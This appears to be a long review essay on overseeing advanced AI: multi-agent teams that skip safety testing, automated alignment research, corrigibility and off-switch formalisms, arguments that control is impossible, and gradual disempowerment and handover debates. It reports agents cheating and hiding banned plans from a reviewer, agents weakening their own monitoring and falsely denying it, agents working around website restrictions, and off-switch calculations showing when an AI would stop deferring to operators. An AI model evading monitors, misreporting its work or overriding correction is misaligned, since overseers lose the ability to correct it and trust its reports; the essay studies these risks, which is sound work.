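Asking several agents to check may produce less checking than asking one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program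 could do both, so the agents had to choose. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's.

The researchers used another model to help them read the agents' transcripts and find out why teams did worse than a single agent. Each programmer in a team kept to its own part. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, noticed fewer dangerous failures when they did, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across five models, and it shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

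The gap varied widely. In building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview's team did only 3 points worse than the single agent. The researchers could not explain the gaps on this task as clearly. An operator who tested only the recommender would have had no warning about the sepsis program.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building programs rather than writing safety assessments. Still, a company that gives each chapter of an assessment to a different agent should worry that none of them will ask whether the assessment as a whole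 makes sense.

### The case for delegating

The best evidence for automated alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to fix ten known faults, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small open models. The agents proposed training methods, trained a model with each one for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

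The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

One experiment closely resembled the step from Agent N to Agent N+1. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated behaviour test covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training.

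These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because fixed tests decided whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to work that people find hard to judge, and that agents have nothing to aim at when a fault has no test. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a banned plan from the automated reviewer. Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the code reviewer and the judge that confirmed suspected cheating, so the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that Opus 4.8 failed to recognise.

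AI reviewers can supplement human reviewers even if they can't replace them. When Anthropic examined past incidents on its website, it found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, all of which skilled engineers had missed.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers going much further, to a point where AI systems do nearly all the safety research and make the strategic decisions too. Redwood, an AI safety research group, thinks this may become the best option available to a developer that is short of time, though it would much prefer more time. It sets demanding conditions:

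- The AI is not scheming, and developers have established this separately, because a schemer would behave well on their tests.
- It works as faithfully on tasks that nobody can check as on those that people can.
- Its judgement matches that of the best human safety researchers, including on questions where feedback is poor or absent.
- It remains open to correction and shutdown, and people keep the long-run decisions about values.

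The AI that developers defer to should also be only a little more capable than the job requires. A stronger AI would be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme, and the weaker one could decide later whether to build it.

Redwood Research thinks this AI can be imperfect as long as it is good enough to make its successors better aligned and wiser, and they will then do the same for theirs. Redwood calls the range of good-enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". It guesses that AIs that start well inside the basin would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. That figure assumes that the hardest part, getting AIs well inside the basin, has already succeeded, and Redwood admits it is unclear how the basin works or how easy it is to reach.

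Redwood suggests a way to look for errors that reviewers miss. Developers could train an AI under deliberately weak supervision, then judge its work with the best supervision they have. If the AI has learned to exploit the weak supervisors, the better ones should notice. By repeating this at several levels of supervision, developers could estimate what happens when even the best is too weak. This is probably the most useful reply to the argument about training, but it still requires developers to predict what happens on tasks that nobody can judge. Redwood doesn't expect such tests to provide high assurance.

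Supporters of AI checking can fairly point out that human safety researchers also make correlated mistakes, and disagree strongly with one another. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says in *An Alien Mind* that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and that people are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. If so, refusing all help from AI would leave the problem unsolved while other developers carried on.

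But the companies' own accounts support using AI for research more than accepting its judgment as final. Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

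### What to demand before accepting an AI-written assurance

Someone who receives a long, convincing safety assessment from a company's agents should give little weight to its persuasiveness, because training may have selected for that. How the agents produced the assessment matters more. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the description with the code. The evaluator kept the final test inaccessible to the agents. The recipient of an assessment can ask for the same safeguards, and for the number of attempts behind each reported success, because the best result from 150 attempts will look better than it is.

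The assessment should list the methods, models, data and assumptions that its pieces of evidence share, and recalculate the estimate with each one removed. In the example of the ten reports, this would change the estimate from 1 in 40 billion to 1 in 41. Safety engineers already draw probability networks to trace such connections, but these can include only connections that someone has noticed. At least one important line of evidence should therefore come from people or from another developer's model.

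The company should also measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose telling one agent to hide mistakes in a body of research while a separate team, with AI help, tries to find them. An assessor should ask how well people and AI reviewers do together, since they will work together in practice, and which mistakes both missed. The company should also name one person who is responsible for the whole assessment and can block the release, and assign one agent to test the complete system.

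When no person can follow an argument, an assessor can ask the agents to turn it into predictions that people can test, and trust it only as far as the results support it. This will sometimes mean rejecting a correct argument, which is harmful if less careful developers don't wait. But if the case for a system's safety depends on the part that nobody can follow, the company should restrict what the system can do as tightly as if there were no assessment.

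## Whether a superintelligence can be stopped and corrected

Reviewers who miss faults do much less harm if the operators can still repair a fault when they find it late. Suppose reviewers find half of a system's remaining faults in each month of use. They would find half the faults in a one-month trial and about 98% in six months. If the system still accepts correction after six months, and no fault has done lasting damage by then, the operators can act on everything they have learned. If it stops accepting correction once the trial ends, they can't repair the faults they find later. A correctable system with mediocre reviewers may therefore be safer than an uncorrectable one with excellent reviewers.

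People can correct a system without approving each of its actions, but Sienicki and Sienicki say they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. They also say that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but lose any acceptable way to operate without it. For example, a hospital whose AI schedules every operation and orders every drug may have a working off switch that staff are afraid to use. These conditions concern the operators and their institutions, but correcting a superintelligence also requires that the system not work against the people trying to correct it.

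### Why a goal gives a reason to resist

Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running and keeps the goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the first formal study of the problem, starts from this observation. A system has a reason to resist shutdown if it can work out that being switched off would make it fail at its task, even if it has no fear of death. Learning that its programmers meant to give it a different goal doesn't remove the system's reason to resist correction, because it judges the change by its current goal, and by that standard the change is usually bad.

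Programmers can stop and rewrite ordinary software as they like. Stopping or correcting a system becomes difficult only when it can consider disabling its shutdown code, persuading its programmers not to use that code, or building another system without it.

A benevolent goal removes some of the danger. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that an AI with the goal of human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but may still have a reason to ensure they never overrule it, because this need not hurt anyone. For example, it could make itself so useful that overruling it becomes unthinkable, leaving people with a veto they could never use. The argument applies to an AI that doesn't treat a veto as evidence that it has misunderstood its goal or made a mistake. Whether a capable AI would treat vetoes as such evidence is a large part of the dispute about off switches.

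### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible system as one that accepts correction from its programmers and does not manipulate them. Preferably, it also helps them alter it or turn it off. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it creates.

They then studied a miniature version of the problem, an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function *U*, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. The designers build *U* from two parts: *U_N*, which describes the agent's normal goal, and *U_S*, which rewards shutting down. The combined function has to meet five requirements:

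- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

If an agent earned a very high score for shutting down, it might do something alarming on purpose so that people would press the shutdown button.

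The score for shutting down must be set carefully. Suppose the agent expects to score 100 if it keeps running, there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and the agent can give up 5 points to either guarantee or prevent the press. If shutting down scores 0, the agent expects 70 points from leaving the button alone and 95 from blocking it, so it blocks it. If shutting down scores 150, the agent expects 115 points from leaving the button alone and 145 from provoking a shutdown, so it provokes one. It leaves the button alone only if shutting down and continuing to run score about the same.

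A method called utility indifference keeps them equal by adding a correction *f* to the shutdown score:

*f* = E[*U_N* | not pressed] − E[*U_S* | pressed]

Here E means the expected value, given the action the agent is considering. The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of its score to change the odds. It will also shut down when someone presses the button. But Soares and colleagues proved that until someone does, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody ever would, and this causes two failures.

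One problem is that the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep the machines it builds stoppable. Suppose it is writing control software for construction equipment, and leaving out the stop command would save a little effort and raise its normal score by 1. It will leave the command out even if a runaway bulldozer would lower its score by 1,000 in a shutdown, because *f* compensates it for the whole loss.

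The other failure is that the agent has a reason to get its button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. Since *f* raises the score after a press to 10 as well, the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing damage whenever its luck was bad, so that people would press the button.

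Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception and interference doesn't work well either. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They wanted a system that never had this incentive, and concluded that nobody knew how to build one.

### Designs since 2015

Some of these failures now have partial fixes. *Human Control* (2023) describes a method called causal indifference, which gives an agent no incentive to influence its instructions but an incentive to prepare for all of them. Such an agent would include the bulldozer's stop command because it might receive an order to stop.

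*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for converting any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent correction at no cost. When it accepts correction, it receives rewards based on that prediction, so it gains nothing by working to resist. The method meets all of the 2015 requirements except the one about building other agents, which an extension addresses.

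*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) proposes changing two of the requirements themselves. An AI would have to shut down on request only in specified circumstances, which makes sense for a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The paper also drops the rule against encouraging a shutdown, because an AI that finds its actions would lead to catastrophe should be free to ask people to stop it. Both changes are reasonable, but someone has to specify the circumstances correctly, and a capable system could use any exception to argue against being shut down.

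Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a more radical change. In most designs, corrigibility restrains an agent that has some other goal, and that goal gives the agent a reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes that the AI's overriding goal should be to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it. Such an AI would keep itself running only because this helped those people stay in control, so an order to shut down would remove its reason to continue. It would also have a reason to repair its off switch if it broke, without being told.

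This is probably the most promising of these ideas, because it removes the conflict that the other designs try to manage. But it depends heavily on the difference between empowering people and manipulating them. An AI that chooses which facts to show a busy operator is doing some of both, and nobody has a precise definition that separates them. The idea is also almost entirely untested. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that had tested it.

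*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes the aim of building a corrigible superintelligence as somewhat paradoxical, since the AI would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, but giving it that value would require solving the alignment problem. It might also accept them to keep people's trust while that was useful. Operators could not rely on this for long, because the AI might stop accepting correction once it no longer needed their trust.

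All the formal designs are also limited in practice because their proofs apply only to agents whose utility function the designers can write down. Developers of today's leading models can't write one down, since they shape a model's behaviour through training and then test what it has learned. The proofs help developers see what to aim for and which tempting shortcuts fail, but they don't show that training will achieve that aim.

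### The off switch and the fallible operator

An AI might accept correction simply because it is trying to get things right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game in which a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

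Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

Now let the person make the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions go ahead with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

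0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot assigns probability *q* to the action being good, where *q* is at least one half, the limit on *e* is 1 − *q*, so the robot defers only to someone who is wrong less often than it expects to be itself.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if *e* is below |
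|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9.998 | 9.999 − 10*e* | 0.01% |

Trained people get about 1 in 100 decisions wrong under good conditions, so a robot that reasoned this way would stop deferring to them once it was about 99% confident. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who had just read an AI debate were wrong 42% of the time, which is too often for even the least confident robot in the table to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might consider its operators similarly unreliable.

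It also matters whether the operator's errors are approving bad actions or blocking good ones. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. An operator like that who never blocked a good action would give the robot no reason to bypass them, but would also provide little protection. If the operator blocked more than about 0.7% of good actions, a robot that was 95% confident its action was good would do better by acting alone. An operator who starts questioning more actions may therefore stop more dangerous ones, but also give the robot more reason to act without approval.

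This behavior could be defended as what a good assistant ought to do, since an operator's vetoes do more harm than good if the AI really is right 95% of the time and the operator only 90%. But the AI relies on its own estimate of how often it is right. If it believes the figure is 95% when it is actually 60%, and the operator is wrong 20% of the time, the AI calculates that acting alone is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2, and deferring 4. This AI would therefore disable the off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when operators need the switch most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an AI with too much confidence in its evaluations will be difficult to correct.

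The robot has more reason to defer when the stakes are higher. If a bad action does 100 units of harm instead of 10, the 95% confident robot should defer to anyone whose error rate is below about 34%, up from 5%. An AI that recognised how bad the worst outcomes could be would therefore accept a much less reliable overseer on the decisions that matter most. But an AI with a flawed goal could fail to recognise the very harm that people cared about.

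Designers could also try to keep the AI uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of a fallible human, that an AI without uncertainty will not defer. Uncertainty does not guarantee deference, though, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

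The AI must also be uncertain about what its goal should be, not just how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and doesn't yet know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to learn more about drugs but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from administering them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that programming errors in how an AI represents people's aims can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

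An AI that defers based on a comparison of error rates is therefore likely to stop deferring as it improves, or as it comes to believe that it has improved. A plan for superintelligence needs a system that accepts correction even when it calculates that the operator is wrong. If an AI that is right 99.99% of the time always defers to an operator who errs once in 100 decisions, the average value falls from 9.998 to 9.899, or by about 1%. That small loss protects against the AI being wrong about itself. With an operator who errs 40% of the time, the loss rises to 40%, and competitors would have a strong reason to do without deference.

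### Proofs that control is impossible

Some researchers think the search for such a system is hopeless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues make the most mathematical version of this argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish or run for ever.

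Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which could determine whether any program would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, one could write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* harmlessly, and then harms people if *T* finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* finishes. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

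The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to give the right answer for every possible program. Developers can instead use a checker that returns "safe" or "don't know" and run only the programs marked safe. Such a checker will reject many harmless programs, but the halting problem doesn't rule it out. Software engineers already work this way. In 2009, a team proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matched its specification, which they could do because they had written the code with the proof in mind.

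Undecidability also limits prediction more than it limits stopping. A timer can stop any program after an hour, even if no one knows whether the program would have finished. And a computer can in principle determine what a program will do in its next million steps by running them in isolation.

This reply is much harder to apply to a superintelligence than to an operating system. "Harms people" has no exact definition for a checker to use. The leading models consist of enormous numbers of learned values that nobody arranged to make a proof possible. A verified program can also give advice that turns out to be disastrous. These obstacles are serious, but they depend on particular systems and the current state of knowledge, so a system designed to be checkable might avoid some of them.

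In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) draws on results from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He points out that nobody has formally proved that control is possible. He also gives the example of ordering an AI to disobey. Obeying that order would mean disobeying it, and disobeying it would mean obeying it, so no AI can carry out every order.

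The paradox is sound but has little practical importance, because operators don't need a machine that can follow self-contradictory orders. Yampolskiy's better example is a passenger who asks a self-driving car to stop. A car under direct control stops in the middle of the motorway, while a car that interprets the request waits for a safe place, and a car that acts on its own view of the passenger's interests may drive to a gym. There is a real trade-off between obedience and good judgement, since the passenger makes fewer decisions as the car's decisions get better informed, but many useful options lie between the extremes. The lack of a proof that control is possible should worry anyone about to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible.

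MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) forecasts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The forecast depends on when and how people would build it, not on control being impossible, so better methods or more time could make it wrong.

### Control Inversion

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of losing control don't establish what control is. Aguirre, however, defines "meaningful human control" by five properties in *Control Inversion* (2025), and argues that human control over a superintelligence could not have them. A designer could build and test some of these properties in advance much more than others.

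| Property | What designers might build and check | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | A power cut-off outside the system's reach | Knowing when to use it, and finding any copies |
| Behavioural boundaries | Limits on the networks, money and machines it can use | Harm through permitted actions, such as giving advice |
| Decision override | A compulsory delay before major actions | Judging the decision before the delay ends |
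| Goal modification | A protected procedure for retraining or replacing it | Confirming that the new goal has taken hold |
| Comprehensibility | Simpler components with checkable records | Reasoning that is too long or strange for people to follow |

Aguirre first argues that control is adversarial. It sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable, and they lose no matter what restrictions they start with. A truly corrigible system would not work against its operators, so the argument can't show that control is impossible in every case. It does show how much control depends on making the system corrigible and being able to tell whether it is.

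*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) challenges the argument on different grounds, using a simulation in which an AI needs authorisation at institutional chokepoints before it can gain control of something important. Suppose a person needs 100 days to work out a plan and ten more to get permission, while a superintelligence needs one day for the plan and the same ten for permission. The chokepoint reduces the superintelligence's advantage from a hundredfold to tenfold. In the simulation, mandatory delays likewise set back the most intelligent agents proportionately more.

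That is a good reason to have chokepoints, but they only work if the system can't get around them, and people run most of them. DeepMind found that models could sway human decisions at least a third of the time without detection, which suggests that a superintelligence might get permission from these people early. A delay is also useful only if somebody uses the extra time.

Aguirre's argument about speed and depth applies even if the AI is not an adversary. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While this executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff then find ways to bypass the boss, because otherwise nothing would get done. Clark finds the argument "quite persuasive", although he helps to run one of the companies Aguirre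 criticises.

Shareholders are a partial counterexample. They meet about once a year and understand little of what a large company does, yet they can limit what its managers may do and replace those managers. They rely on auditors, courts and junior employees, who work at the same speed as the managers and have their own reasons to report wrongdoing. Operators of a superintelligence would need AI systems in those roles, which brings the problems of shared errors. So this argument holds in a weaker form. Checkable limits could let people shut down a very fast system, keep it within boundaries and override it to some extent, but wouldn't help them understand its decisions.

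The strongest remaining argument is about the conditions around the system rather than the system itself. Companies are racing each other, they save money by delegating more to AI, and AI systems might spread beyond anyone's reach. Proving that a checkable superintelligence could exist wouldn't solve these problems, because building one would probably take longer and a competitor could skip the work. Aguirre accepts that formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and expanded gradually, might in theory make control possible, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. This concession makes his case more convincing, but it also turns a claim that superintelligence is "fundamentally uncontrollable" into a claim about what developers are likely to do.

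### Agents that worked around restrictions in 2026

Two companies reported relevant failures in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, in a "benign" way, but had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

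Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a small Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting the tip and telling them about it.

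These cases show that current agents sometimes treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing a task. Whatever the cause, this is a failure of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it, because a corrigible system preserves its operators' ability to correct it. The behavior doesn't require a survival instinct, which supports their view that ordinary goals are enough to cause trouble. The OpenAI cases show that a company can leave its monitoring within reach of the agents it monitors. The false tip shows that even a harmless, clumsy action can go unnoticed for weeks.

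The incidents provide much less evidence about superintelligence. None of them shows an agent with a lasting aim of its own or a plan to escape correction, and both companies could investigate and change their procedures. This isn't reassuring either, because the companies could report only what they had detected, and a more capable system that weakened its monitoring might leave nothing to detect. The number of published cases is also a poor measure of how often such incidents happen, since it depends on how many tasks the agents performed and how hard anyone looked.

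The incidents support keeping the means of stopping a system out of its reach. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found that users who regained control of an agent generally did so from outside the conversation, for instance through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, police officers who entered an apartment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning process, with gentler options to use before a full shutdown, such as slowing, pausing and isolating the agent. Operators are more likely to act on a vague suspicion if they can pause one part of a system for an hour than if they can only turn off everything.

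Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and some actions can't be made reversible afterwards because they destroy the information needed to reverse them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes someone who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and discovered that it had bought a dozen. An agent with permission only to report would have returned a list. Operators can restrict permissions in the same way for far more dangerous actions, but they have to do so before they switch the system on.

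## Whether people should stay in charge for years or hand over

Operators can restrict a system's permissions before they switch it on, but they or their successors can lift the restrictions later. Even a superintelligence that accepts every correction and follows every instruction from its authorised operators could do great harm if those operators came to want bad things or were replaced by worse people. The operators might also keep their posts after their decisions had stopped making any difference.

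### Persuasion and shifting values

An obedient system could manipulate its operators without anyone intending it. Suppose a minister reads the system's summary of the day's decisions every morning, and developers train the system partly on whether ministers are satisfied. The system will learn which wordings win approval, as Mitchell and colleagues fear would happen with tired reviewers. After a few years, most of what the minister knows about how earlier decisions turned out will also come from the summaries. The system that made a bad recommendation could then also be the one reporting that it worked.

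Other people's AI systems could deliberately manipulate the operators. The operators' own system could screen the messages they receive and warn them, but Wei Dai, a cryptographer and early writer on AI safety, doubts that defence would keep up with attack. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he argues that people, like machine-learning systems, can go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from and on inputs designed to fool them. Defenders have no agreed test for telling a corrupted change of mind from a good one, whereas attackers can measure success by whether the target votes, pays or signs.

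Dai also worries about AI systems that sincerely try to help. They might offer options that people can't resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. They might also put people in situations that their values didn't prepare them for. For example, most people think it's fair for each person to get one vote. If a system made it possible to copy minds, the operators would have to decide whether a million copies of one voter should get a million votes, and their intuitions might be worthless.

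Protecting the operators' values from all influence would be a mistake. Many people in the eighteenth century accepted slavery, and a system that shielded them from persuasion would have preserved that view. Operators could instead make important changes slowly and take advice from systems built by different developers. These measures work best against sudden changes. If each year's panel compares the rules only with last year's and lets 1% of them change, about 40% of the original rules will be gone after 50 years. Comparing the rules with a founding document would expose the drift but also make it harder to correct the founders' mistakes.

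### Capture and succession

An obedient superintelligence will obey whoever gains authority over it. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and clerks, who could refuse orders or leak them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing these people. Corrigibility doesn't protect against a takeover, because a system that empowers its designated operators will also empower a faction that takes control of who is designated. Designers could add limits that no operator can override, but then no operator could fix a mistake in those limits.

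A faction may also mean well. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that the essayist Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies build dangerously powerful AI as early as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to an openly domineering plan to win the AI race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". The plan responds to a real problem, because a careful company that stopped would leave the lead to others. But any group can reason this way, so its sincerity is weak evidence that it should have the power.

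Even if the first people in charge use the system well, their successors may not. Suppose the head of the governing body changes every eight years, and each change has a 2% chance of installing someone who will misuse the system. Over a century, with twelve changes, the chance that no such person takes charge is 78%. A council depends less on any one person, but if a council of 15 replaces one member a year, a faction that controls appointments could get a majority in eight years.

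The physicist Max Tegmark considered what a lasting governing body would need in *Life 3.0* (2017). In a scenario he calls the "enslaved god", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth, with good or terrible results depending on who controls it. Tegmark thinks its controllers would have to strike several balances:

- A single leader is efficient, but power can corrupt the leader and succession is risky.
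- The body has to prevent a few members from taking over, and also avoid breaking up into fragments or sinking into bureaucracy.
- If it is too open, outsiders or the AI can change its values. If it is too closed, it can't learn.
- If its goals drift too much, a utopia can turn into a dystopia. If they never change, it can't adapt to new technology.

Most organisations fall apart within years or decades. Tegmark's best example of a lasting one is the Catholic Church, which has survived for two millennia, though critics accuse it of changing both too much and too little. An organisation can also survive and still make serious errors. Between 1378 and 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope, each with supporters who considered him legitimate. In a dispute like that, an obedient superintelligence would have to decide whom to obey, because no undisputed authority could tell it.

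*What Success Might Look Like* describes a more hopeful version of permanent human authority. A human-led international institution sets the core values of nearly all powerful AI systems and can change them at any time. Alice, who runs a superintelligence company, can't follow its research, but her AI assistant Bob explains how it will affect people and which decisions are hers to make. AI systems from another company question Bob about his intentions. A human liaison officer also talks to him, but could never catch an AI that meant to deceive.

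The essay assumes the technical and political problems are solved, since it is meant to describe a goal rather than a way of reaching it. Even so, the arrangement depends on human effort. If Alice stopped trying, the AI systems would still do everything well for a long time, but if everyone in her position stopped, the system would eventually fail. Because nothing would go wrong at first, Alice and her successors would have to stay diligent for decades without the feedback that keeps people vigilant.

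### When institutions stop needing people

People can also lose their influence without a coup, a bad leader or a disobedient AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, and that AI could gradually remove that need.

For example, companies might replace most of their staff with AI because it is cheaper. Wages fall, so the government collects less income tax and relies more on taxing companies that own AI. This gives it more reason to favor those companies over its citizens. People still vote, but AI systems run the campaigns and write most of what voters read. New laws make it easier to automate, and more companies do so. Kulveit and colleagues stress this interaction between institutions because citizens who have lost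 economic power may not have enough political power left to win it back.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of them are less accountable to their citizens than states that rely on taxes. But Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that the institutions people build before the money arrives matter a lot.

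Competition makes it hard to resist handing over control to AI. Suppose two companies start at the same size, but one requires human review, which slows its annual growth by two percentage points. After 50 years it will be about 37% as large as its rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that whatever their original goal, organisations end up bringing the AI future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

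Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people have overestimated how fast this is happening. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that someone who heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. This is fair evidence against the faster forecasts, but weaker evidence about who makes the decisions, because people can keep their jobs while approving choices that AI systems have made. Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, society may have to give up many basic principles of liberalism.

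People might lose their understanding before they lose any formal power. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Operators could then still sign every order, but they could not tell which orders mattered.

### The argument over handover

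If people are likely to lose their influence anyway, perhaps they should deliberately hand it to an AI they have chosen. In October and November 2026, people argued publicly about this idea under the name "handoverism".

Scott Alexander defended handover in October in *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that AI may come to perform better than people do. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the dispute, Parekh (2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth even if this harms human interests. A handoverist still puts human interests first, but thinks that aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible.

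His essay describes five versions, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In the God version, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reads him as preferring this version.

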